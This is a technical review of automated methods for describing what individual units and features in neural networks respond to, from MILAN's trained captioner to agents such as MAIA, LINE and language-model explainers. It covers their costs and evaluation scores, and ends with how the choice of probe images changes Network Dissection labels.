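For each of the 20,272 units, three workers on Mechanical Turk each wrote one sentence about its 15 masked images, which highlighted the places where the unit's activation was in its top 1%. The instructions included a warning that the highlighted regions "might all show the same thing, or they might show several different things". To qualify, workers had to pick the best descriptions for two units from another network.

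MILAN's annotators wrote about 60,000 descriptions. Each took 30 seconds and cost $0.08, for a total of roughly 500 hours and $4,900. Network Dissection also relied on human annotation, but its annotations were of images, while MILAN's described units. The captioner could therefore learn which features of an exemplar set people find worth mentioning.

People often described the same unit differently. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and all three could be accurate. The wording also changed with depth. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, adjectives fell from 24% of the words at the first layer to 10% at the fifth, while nouns rose from 38% to 46%. This fits the earlier finding that colors and textures dominate the early layers and objects dominate the late ones.

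### How MILAN writes a description

The captioner is a modified version of Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 model for describing single photographs. The original model divides a photograph into locations and decides, before writing each word, how much weight to give each location. MILAN replaces the locations with the 15 exemplar images, which it processes as follows:

1. A ResNet-101 that has already learned to classify ImageNet pictures processes the whole image. MILAN takes the activation maps from its first convolutional layer and its four main stages, so the result covers colors and textures as well as objects.
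2. MILAN multiplies each map by the unit's mask and adds up the values, which leaves one number per channel.
3. It joins these numbers into one long list for the image.

A decoder then writes the description one word at a time, and before each word it recalculates how much weight to give each of the 15 lists. It is an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running memory of the words so far, and it stops after at most 15 words and punctuation marks. Training changes only the decoder, not the ResNet-101.

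The captioner depends on the ResNet-101, so it will have difficulty describing patterns that this network barely represents. The masks also don't completely remove the surroundings, because MILAN applies them after the ResNet-101 has processed the image, when each value in the deeper feature maps already reflects a large part of the image.

### Why the most probable phrase is not the best one

For an exemplar set $E$, the captioner gives every possible description $d$ a probability, $p(d \mid E)$. Choosing the most probable description would favor phrases common in the training data. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, measured this tendency in a captioner for ordinary photographs. They took the five most frequent captions in its training data, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". For each new picture, they kept only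 the captions that mentioned an object missing from it. On 73% of the pictures, the captioner gave at least one of these wrong captions a higher probability than at least one correct caption written by a person. This condition is lenient, because one unusual human caption is enough to meet it, but the captioner was clearly strongly biased toward familiar sentences.

Hernandez and colleagues adopted Wang and colleagues' remedy of ranking captions by mutual information. Their score is pointwise mutual information (PMI), as in CLIP-Dissect, but for whole phrases instead of single words. A vague phrase such as "objects" scores poorly because people use it for many units, which makes its general probability, $p(d)$, high. A separate language model estimates $p(d)$ from the text of MILANNOTATIONS, without images.

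Correcting fully for $p(d)$ also penalizes common function words such as "the", which leads to clumsy phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced the weight of the correction to 0.2:

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The reduced weight makes the correction quite mild. Suppose a specific phrase is $r$ times rarer in general than a vague one. With full PMI, the specific phrase scores higher unless the captioner assigns the vague one more than $r$ times as much probability for this exemplar set. With the reduced weight, this threshold drops to $r^{0.2}$. If "dog noses" is 100 times rarer than "animals", then "animals" scores higher if the captioner assigns it more than about 2.5 times as much probability.

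MILAN can't score every possible phrase, so it first uses beam search to find 50 to which the captioner assigns high probability. It then ranks these 50 by the weighted score. This means it can't choose a precise, informative description that the beam search missed.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared its output with human descriptions of units that it had not seen in training. Their measure was BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as by exact wording. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The measure matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities in both directions, and combines the two averages. Even unrelated sentences get a fairly high raw score $R$, so *BERTScore* (2019) proposes rescaling it:

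$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b},$$

where $b$ is the average score of a million random pairs of sentences. Unrelated texts then score about 0 and identical ones 1. The values near zero in the next table suggest that Hernandez and colleagues used the rescaled version. For each row, they trained MILAN on all the other networks in the collection.

| Network tested | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioner without PMI | MILAN |
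|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The scores for logical formulas are almost meaningless, because a formula containing "AND NOT" doesn't resemble an English phrase and could score close to zero even if it marked exactly the right pixels. Network Dissection's single words are at a smaller disadvantage, but MILAN still benefits from having learned its phrasing from the same kind of descriptions that served as the answers. The fairest comparison is with the captioner alone, and adding PMI to it improved the score by 0.01 to 0.08.

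Hernandez and colleagues also tested how well the captioner transfers to unfamiliar kinds of networks:

| Units used for training | Units used for testing | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network | The other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| All convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
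| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

Captioners described units in a new architecture about as well as new units in some networks they had trained on. The clearest loss was for BigGAN, where descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.52 when the captioner had trained on the same network, but 0.34 when it had trained only on classifiers. The other scores are hard to compare because each comes from different test units, and some units are harder to describe than others.

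Human descriptions also had low BERTScores when compared with each other. The average score between two annotators ranged from 0.17 for the scene-trained ResNet-152 to 0.27 for the scene-trained AlexNet. MILAN scored 0.31 and 0.37 on those networks, so its descriptions resembled the human ones more than the human ones resembled each other.

MILAN's score doesn't mean that it describes units better than people do. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, against 4.5 for people, and use about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. A short, typical phrase can be moderately similar to three human descriptions that have little in common. The scoring method may also have helped MILAN, since comparing a description with the closest of three human answers gives a higher score than comparing it with one.

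### What MILAN gets wrong

Two descriptions can also get a good BERTScore when one of them is wrong. For one AlexNet unit, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". The phrases share a word and their other words are related, so the score is probably high, but at least one description has the direction wrong.

Hernandez and colleagues identified three common types of failure. MILAN sometimes gives an unfamiliar thing the name of something else. For example, it described a unit for "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", whose images included brass instruments, as "noodle dishes". In other cases its descriptions are vague, such as "similar color patterns" for a BigGAN unit that a person had described as "sea life". It can also describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region, as when it labeled one DINO unit "athletes" although the highlighted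 regions showed the crowd. The late masking may contribute to this mistake, since information about the players can still reach the decoder.

MILAN also had trouble with units that respond to several things. For a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, it mentioned only the dogs. For a unit that a person had described as "sign or monument, keyboard", its description began with "sewer cover", repeated "text on a sign" twice, and broke off partway through a third repetition when it reached the length limit. Oikarinen and Weng, who presented a competing method, also found MILAN's descriptions sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong.

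### What the agreement scores can show

The annotators and MILAN described each unit from the same 15 images. Agreement between their descriptions shows that the captioner can stand in for a person on this task, which makes human-style descriptions available for networks nobody has paid to annotate. But if the 15 images are misleading, the two descriptions can match and still not fit the unit.

Suppose a unit responds to anything long and thin, but its 15 strongest images happen to show snakes. A person and MILAN both write "snakes", so the score is perfect, but nobody has checked whether ropes activate the unit or whether most pictures of snakes do. Exclusions are especially hard to establish, because an exemplar set contains only images that activate the unit. Fifteen pictures of grass near animals can't show that the unit ignores grass without animals.

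Oikarinen and colleagues object to the measure because it depends on each unit having one correct description that researchers can find. They doubt this holds for polysemantic units and for units that respond to graphic patterns with no common name, and they recommend measuring how well a description matches the unit's activations instead. The disagreement among the annotators supports their objection. A method that produces "long, thin objects" loses points when the reference description is "brown snakes", even if "long, thin objects" is correct.

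Hernandez and colleagues called the tests a sanity check on the captioner and didn't present the scores as proof that the descriptions were reliable. They argued that a tool for interpreting networks has to be judged by its usefulness, so they tried MILAN on three practical problems.

### Removing units by the grammar of their descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues first asked whether the wording of a description can predict how much a network depends on a unit. They used MILAN to describe 1,024 units in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then ranked the units in seven ways: by the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives or prepositions in the description, by its length, by the depth of its grammatical structure, and by the largest difference in meaning between any two of its words. They then removed units from the top of each ranking, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy after every step. As a control,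 they did the same with five random orders.

Removing units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy much faster than removing units at random. Removing units whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words did less damage than random removal. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that units for attributes and spatial relations are relatively important, and that units that respond to unrelated things matter less.

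The random control rules out the explanation that removing any units would do the same damage, but it doesn't account for the layer a unit is in. Units whose descriptions had many adjectives were concentrated in the early layers, and those whose descriptions had dissimilar words in the late ones. Early layers in a ResNet-18 have far fewer units, and everything after them depends on their output. Half of the 1,024 units are in the last stage, so a random order removes mostly late units. A better control would have removed random units from the same layers. Without it, the experiment may only show that removing units from early layers does more damage.

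The grammar of the descriptions also depends partly on the captioner. In the transfer tests, about 20% of the words in MILAN's descriptions were adjectives, compared with 9% in the human ones. Nobody checked all the descriptions by hand, but Hernandez and colleagues looked at units near the top of each ranking and found some errors, including a unit for brass instruments that MILAN had described as flutes.

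They then ran an altered-image test like Mu and Andreas's. MILAN's description of one unit mentioned both animals and vehicles. When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the network's prediction changed to "amphibian", an ImageNet category that contains amphibious vehicles. They interpreted it as an animal category, but the prediction is a fairly reasonable response to the pasted object and is weak evidence that the unit confuses animals with vehicles.

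### Face units in networks trained on blurred faces

Some researchers blur the faces in training images to protect people's privacy. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to test whether networks trained on such images still develop units for faces. MILAN described units in 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces and, as a control, the same units in networks trained on the ordinary version. The exemplar sets contained only unblurred images, to show how the units respond to real faces.

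They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every matching unit themselves. They found 213 units for human faces in the ordinary networks and 142, a third fewer, in the networks trained on blurred faces. Several of those 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or Asian faces.

In this study, MILAN found candidate units and people then inspected them, so they could catch a unit that MILAN had wrongly described as "dog face". But they inspected only units whose descriptions contained one of the five words, so any face unit with a different description went uncounted. The true totals could be higher, and the one-third reduction is accurate only if MILAN missed a similar share of face units in both groups. The finding about women's and Asian faces is less certain, because it depends on people's judgments of the images that activated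 the units most strongly. Hernandez and colleagues note that these units don't respond exclusively to one group.

### Removing units that respond to text

The last study used descriptions to repair a network that had learned a misleading shortcut. The network, a ResNet-18, was trained on ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 pictures each, and half of the pictures had the correct category name written in the corner. It could therefore learn to read the label instead of recognizing the object. Each of the 1,000 test pictures had a randomly chosen category name in the corner, usually the wrong one. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of pictures without the misleading text.

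MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Hernandez and colleagues removed each of these 300 units separately and measured how much accuracy fell on a held-out part of the training data, where any text was correct. They then removed the units one after another, starting with those that had affected accuracy least. Removing the first 13 raised accuracy on the test with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points, or 49 more correct pictures, which closed slightly less than half of the gap caused by the text.

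This experiment had a better control than the grammar study. Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the units by the same measure of importance, ignoring the descriptions, and removed them in the same way. Accuracy improved by less than one point, so the descriptions provided information that the importance measure did not.

However, the figure of 13 units comes from tracking accuracy on the misleading test itself, which someone repairing a real network usually wouldn't have. When Hernandez and colleagues instead chose the stopping point using held-out training data, which is more realistic, they removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points. Nobody had to check the 300 descriptions, but people had to know that text was the problem to choose the search words. The experiment also covered only one network and an artificial shortcut, so it shows that this kind of repair is possible but not how often it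 would work.

### Later trained decoders

Other researchers kept the idea of training a model to turn activations into words, but changed what it learned from or how it wrote. LaViSE, which Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, introduced within months of MILAN, doesn't need descriptions of units. It learns from ordinary image collections in which people have named the objects. For each object, it takes the activations of an entire layer in the object's region and learns to convert them into a word vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word. If $\hat{v}$ is the output, $v_t$ the vector of the correct word and $v_c$ that of a wrong one, training reduces

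$$\max(0,\; 1 - v_t \cdot \hat{v} + v_c \cdot \hat{v}).$$

The penalty reaches zero once the output matches the correct word better than the wrong one by a margin of 1. Because related words have similar vectors, the trained model can also produce words that were not among the object names. It outputs a ranked list of words from a vocabulary of 400,000, instead of a phrase.

LaViSE labels a unit by comparing its activation map with those of the other units in the layer. It gives more weight to units that are active in the same places, then converts the weighted activations into words. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, human raters judged the top word correct for 46% of units in the last stage, compared with 24% for Network Dissection. In the previous stage, the figures were 26% and 20%.

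Since LaViSE uses the activations of the whole layer, it could describe the images and ignore the unit. Yang and colleagues tested this by leaving out the weighting. Precision fell only from 0.70 to 0.66 on a network trained and labeled with the same collection of everyday photographs, but from 0.44 to 0.02 on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 labeled with a different collection. When they applied the method to a network with random weights, the share of annotated concepts that appeared among LaViSE's top five words dropped from 22.6% to 0.9%, which is good evidence that the labels depend on what the network has learned.

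*DeViL: Decoding Vision features into Language* (Dani, Rio-Torto et al., 2023) replaces MILAN's small decoder with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a translation network to convert a vision network's activations into a prompt for it. The translation network can learn from three million ordinary captioned images from the web. When trained this way, DeViL describes what a layer encodes at a particular location, not what a single unit responds to.

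Web captions describe whole pictures, but DeViL needs to describe single locations and layers. Dani and colleagues therefore randomly left out some locations and layers during training, so that the translation network learned to work with partial information. When they used only the last layer, a standard measure of caption quality was 75.9 with these omissions and 4.7 without them.

Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on MILANNOTATIONS to compare it directly with MILAN. DeViL's average BERTScore over the 13 transfer and within-network tests was 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, a simple captioner that also uses a pretrained language model, reached 0.381. DeViL scored 0.384 when it used the same type of image network as MILAN, so better image features don't explain the gain. The gain is small and probably comes from the pretrained language model. DeViL beat ClipCap more clearly on other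 measures of caption quality.

*MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024) kept MILAN's LSTM decoder and focused on long descriptions. The average human description has about five words, but the longest in the data has 47. MAMI's decoder combines three ways of choosing which images to focus on before each word. For a unit that a person had described with a long list including building tops, chairs and pizza, MILAN produced "roofs and roofs" and MAMI produced "pizza and roofs".

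The MAMI experiments used only the networks trained on Places365, and retrained MILAN on the same data for comparison. With all three networks combined, BERTScore rose from 0.473 to 0.481. On each individual network, MAMI beat the retrained MILAN but lost to at least one simpler version that used a single method of focusing, so the evidence for combining all three methods is weak.

Even with these changes, training the part that connects activations to words still required human-written text. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) considered MILAN brittle outside its small training set and replaced the trained captioner with general-purpose models that they could use without further training.

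## The human work that remained, and the move to language-model explainers

All the methods described so far can label a new unit without a person looking at it first, but they rely on descriptions that people made earlier of pixels, pictures or other units. How much work this saves depends on how often researchers can reuse those descriptions and how much checking the labels need.

### Work done once

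Network Dissection relied on about 541,000 annotations of objects, parts and materials, each made by a person marking where a concept appears in an image. If each annotation took 30 seconds, as long as a MILAN annotator needed to describe a unit, the total would be about 4,500 hours, enough for one person to describe ResNet-50's 3,904 units 139 times. The 30 seconds is a guess, and tracing an outline may well take longer. But Bau and colleagues only had to merge existing collections, and they could reuse the annotations for every network.

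CLIP learned from a far larger amount of human writing, but people had already written those texts to go with their pictures, not to explain neural networks. Oikarinen and Weng say that CLIP-Dissect needs no labeled data, meaning that nobody has to annotate anything for it.

Hernandez and colleagues paid for 60,816 human descriptions to train MILAN, enough to describe each of ResNet-50's 3,904 units almost 16 times, or to cover five networks of that size with three descriptions per unit. MILAN saves human work once it has labeled more units than those descriptions would have covered. This is realistic, since Hernandez and colleagues applied MILAN to some of the units in 24 networks for their study of blurred faces alone.

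| Method | Human work done once | Time to label ResNet-50's 3,904 units |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by eye | None | 32.5 hours of a person's time |
| Network Dissection | About 541,000 marked cases, plus scene and texture labels | More than 4 hours of computing |
| Logical formulas | The same annotations | More than 14 hours of computing |
| MILAN | 60,816 descriptions, about 500 hours | 56 minutes of computing |
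| CLIP-Dissect | Texts written for other purposes, and a word list | 4 minutes of computing |

Oikarinen and Weng measured the computing times on one graphics card. The one-time work is enough only for networks that process fairly ordinary photographs. For a network that processes medical scans, Network Dissection would need new outlines, MILAN would probably need new descriptions, and CLIP-Dissect would need a medical version of CLIP.

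### Checking the labels

Testing these methods also took human work. For Network Dissection, raters judged the labels of 882 AlexNet units. Oikarinen and Weng's two evaluators made 1,000 judgments of CLIP-Dissect's labels, and Mechanical Turk workers made about 4,600 more at $0.05 each. Such tests produce an average, so users know to expect errors but not which labels are wrong.

Automatic labeling saves much less work if someone checks every label. At $0.05 per check, checking each of the 3,904 labels once costs about $195. Having one person write every description costs $312 at MILAN's rate of $0.08. The payments come from two different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking a label costs more than half as much as writing one. Comparing a label with only the top ten images is also a weak check. A crowd test in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) that covers the whole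 range of activations costs about $2.20 per label, or 27 times the price of a written description.

The labels save more work when people use them as an index. In the study of blurred faces, Hernandez and colleagues only had to inspect the units that matched their search words, instead of going through two dozen networks. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, they warn that the descriptions are partial and possibly noisy, and that MILAN complements rather than replaces careful expert review.

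### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a general language model to check the explanations as well as to write them. They worked at OpenAI and studied the units of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These units respond to text instead of images, and each has one activation per token, which is a word or part of a word. The larger model GPT-4 did the explaining. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

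1. **Explain.** The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and find the 20 that activate the unit most. GPT-4 receives these texts with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives the explanation and a text without activations, and predicts the unit's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

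Suppose a unit responds only to the word "rain", but the explanation is "words about weather". For the text "It may rain today", the simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 9 and 1, while the real ones are 0, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is 0.99. For "Snow fell there", it might predict 9, 2 and 0, while the real activations are all 0. Across both texts, the correlation drops to 0.64. The score can therefore reveal that an explanation is too broad, but only if some of the test texts fit the explanation without activating the unit.

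Correlation doesn't show whether the explanation captures the unit's effect on the rest of the network. For this, Bills and colleagues used a second score. They replaced the unit's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

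Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation of unit $n$, and $\mu$ is the unit's average activation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Oikarinen and Weng's strictest test of linear explanations has the same form. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

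*Language models can explain neurons in language models* generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, only about 0.3% of the total. The vast majority scored poorly, and scores were lower for larger models. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, although the test texts included some that activate each neuron most strongly. Short explanations were bound to fail for neurons that respond to many unrelated things.

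Bills and colleagues found several ways to raise the scores. More capable models wrote better explanations. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Training the explained model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its activation, raised scores too. They also tried explaining directions in a layer, which are weighted combinations of its neurons, instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to fit the simulated activations better, and then repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718.

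Contractors still wrote explanations for comparison, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. An explanation could in principle help GPT-4 predict activations without making sense to a human reader, so people also judged the explanations, and they preferred those with higher scores. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the highest-scoring explanations were far from faithful. The main advance was that every explanation was tested automatically.

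### Describe-and-Dissect: three general models in a row

Bai and colleagues applied general-purpose models to image networks in a method called Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). It needs no training and no word list.

First, DnD adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the probe set. The crops preserve some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect discards, and the full images preserve the scene. The captioning model BLIP then describes each of the images and crops that activate the unit most. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo uses these captions to write five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common. It isn't given the images, so it can't recover details that BLIP left out.

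The last step tests the candidates. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, draws ten images for each one. DnD runs all 50 through the network under study and ranks them by the unit's activation. Candidate $j$ then gets the score

$$\big(N - \text{Rank}(R_j)\big) \cdot E_j.$$

$N$ is the number of candidates, and $R_j$ is the average squared rank of the candidate's five best images. $R_j$ is 11 if those images rank first to fifth and 66 if they rank sixth to tenth. $\text{Rank}(R_j)$ orders the candidates from the lowest average to the highest. $E_j$ is the CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the unit's original top images, so a candidate scores lower if its images activate the unit but look unlike the originals.

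If a unit's top photographs all show birds on branches, DnD can compare pictures for "birds" with pictures for "branches", but only if the language model proposes both labels. In a test with 400 human ratings, this final comparison step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. It made no difference in the first main stage of ResNet-50, where the candidate labels may have been too alike. Most of DnD's performance therefore comes from the captions and the summary.

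Bai and colleagues also tested how much the captioner mattered by replacing BLIP with CLIP and a list of 20,000 common words. On ResNet-50's output units, the similarity between labels and correct names fell only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.447. Output units stand for categories with short names, so this test gives little advantage to a model that can write full sentences. In the hidden layers, they found that single-word captions made the final descriptions much less expressive.

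### MAIA: an agent that runs experiments

DnD always follows the same steps, whereas MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model choose what to try next. An agent is a language model that can use tools and act on the results. Atkinson and Feucht explain that MAIA starts with a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and a description of the available tools. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then writes code to run an experiment. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit existing ones or request a description of an image. After seeing the neuron's activations, it can propose another experiment or answer the question.

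For the bird on a branch, MAIA could remove the bird from a photograph and measure how far the activation falls. This is closer to how a researcher would investigate a unit than MILAN's use of 15 fixed images. On artificial units whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had used the same tools.

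However, MAIA can cost more than human reading. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o in 2025, describing 100 units cost about $65 in a ResNet-50 and $116 in a vision transformer, including second attempts for the roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, that had no description after the first. At the ResNet-50 rate, labeling 3,904 units would cost about $2,540, compared with $937 for three human descriptions of each. MAIA also runs experiments, while MILAN's annotators only looked at pictures. But it costs about eight times as much per unit as a single human description, so it is hard to justify by labor savings alone.

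Oikarinen and colleagues tried three smaller open models to reduce the cost, but these often failed to produce working code or forgot the images. Later projects have adapted MAIA to other models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built on MAIA's tools and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agent can reuse results from earlier experiments directly in new code, which the original MAIA couldn't do. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shorter set of instructions for models that run on researchers' own computers. They tell the agent to use one to three image prompts or edits at a time and to give its conclusion after 25 rounds.

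### Labels for millions of features

The agent in *AnyBottle* labels the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder often has far more features than the original layer has neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the largest Llama 3.1 models could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features to explain. Labeling 100 million features at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 400 working years. Labeling them at MAIA's ResNet-50 rate would cost $65 million.

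Researchers therefore need a procedure that takes little work per feature at this scale, and the approach from Bills and colleagues is easy to apply to them. A feature has an activation for every token, just as a neuron does, so a language model can explain it from the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues used a similar approach in 2024 to explain features of Anthropic's Claude.

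*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the idea to a model that processes images and text together. For each feature, a language model receives up to five of the most strongly activating samples and writes a one-sentence description in a single call. It then receives other samples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and marks the ones that fit the description. The description's F1 score combines the share of marked samples that activate the feature with the share of activating samples that the language model marked. Adding heatmaps of the important image regions typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results.

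This check takes less work than simulating every activation, but it is easier to pass. If a feature responds only to white dogs, the description "dogs" fits all the activating samples. A few random samples may contain no dogs, and the description then gets a perfect score.

All these methods label a feature by what activates it. Others describe what changes in the model's output when researchers strengthen the feature.

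### LINE: guessing from words and scores

*LINE* (April 2026) returns to single units in image networks. It uses DnD's idea of testing labels on generated images, but repeats the test so that each result can influence the next guess.

The method begins with the 1,000 ImageNet categories and 50 photographs of each. It puts the five categories that activate the unit most on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and scores all ten again on generated images. Each round then has four steps:

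1. The language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept from different angles and in different lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the program records the unit's activations.
4. The average activation becomes the concept's score on the scoreboard.

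After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept that covers the top three. The program tests this concept too, and the highest-scoring concept on the whole scoreboard becomes the label. For one unit, the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", with "physical exercise" as the broader concept.

The language model works only from words and scores and never sees a picture. This keeps the method simple enough for a small model, and it needs about 105 generated pictures per unit. But the method doesn't identify which part of a picture raised the activation. If the generator always draws weightlifters in a gym, a unit that responds to gym equipment could get the label "weightlifting".

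The choice of score also affects what the label means. *LINE* uses the average activation because AUC often reaches its maximum and can't separate two good candidates. The search therefore favors concepts that activate the unit most strongly, as activation maximization does, but it changes words instead of pixels. The highest-scoring concept may describe only a small part of what the unit responds to. Users can check the scoreboard for other high-scoring concepts, which may show that the unit is polysemantic.

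On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies. Finding these concepts is an advantage over using a fixed list, but the proportion also suggests that a good list would have been enough in most cases.

### What changed and what stayed

| Method | Starting evidence | Source of the words | How it chooses or tests a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Photographs with outlined contents | Broden's concepts | Overlap of masks (IoU) |
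| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabeled photographs | A word list | CLIP's match with the top 100 images |
| MILAN | 15 top images with masks | A decoder trained on human descriptions | Weighted PMI |
| Bills and colleagues | 20 top texts | GPT-4 | Correlation with simulated activations |
| DnD | Top images and crops | BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Activations on generated images, and CLIP similarity |
| MAIA | Usually top images | GPT-4V | The agent's judgment after its experiments |
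| LINE | ImageNet categories and their scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Average activation on generated images |

The unit being explained still gives one number per image or token, even when it is a sparse autoencoder feature. Most newer methods also kept the exemplar set. Bills and colleagues' method and DnD begin with the inputs that activate a unit most, so their first guess can be misleading for the same reasons as MILAN's. MAIA and DnD can correct some of these mistakes with new images. LINE avoids the exemplar set but starts from ImageNet's categories, which people defined and sorted photographs into.

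The biggest change was that general language models supplied the words, replacing both the fixed vocabulary and the decoder that researchers had to train on descriptions of units. Users can also switch to a better model when one appears, whereas improving MILAN would require more descriptions or a new captioner. More flexible wording doesn't guarantee a better label, though, and neither DnD nor MAIA beat CLIP-Dissect overall in Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

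The matching rule also changed. CLIP-Dissect and MILAN need an explicit penalty for words or phrases that fit many units. LINE has no such penalty, but its test images can have a similar effect. If a unit responds to dog noses, pictures generated for "animals" will include many that barely activate it, which lowers the average activation. Unlike the older methods, which could only compare a label with existing images, the newer ones can create images to test it.

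People still need to read the labels critically. When Bai and colleagues used DnD on a network that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, it labeled 42% of the units in the last stage "fishing". They removed all of these units, and the accuracy for every land type stayed the same. The units were probably inactive on satellite images, and the label may have come from the ordinary photographs they had added to the probe set. DnD produced the label without human help, but people had to notice how common it was and test whether the units mattered.

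## How labels depend on the images shown and the activations kept

As the "fishing" labels suggest, a label depends on which images researchers run through a network and which activations they keep. Changing either can change the label, even though the network stays the same.

### Two collections, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label the same scene-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden. In the last hidden layer, 123 units passed the 0.04 cutoff on both sets. Of these, 60 had very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the full list, so about half of the labels depended on which images were used.

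| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

The two collections use different lists of labels, so the experiment changed the available labels as well as the images. Network Dissection also sets each unit's threshold anew for each collection. If a collection contains no pool tables, 0.5% of a pool-table unit's values still count as active, and the program looks for the concept that best overlaps with those values.

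A unit could also respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a very rare concept can't reach 0.04 even if every example activates the unit, so a low score may only mean that a collection has few examples of the concept. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

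They advise choosing a probe set similar to the network's training data. To measure similarity, they retrained only the network's final layer on each probe set, using the network's original predictions as the correct answers. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of these predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is the closer match. Its labels still have the lower IoU for all five units in the table, so a higher IoU doesn't mean that a probe set is the better choice.

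### Noise too faint to see

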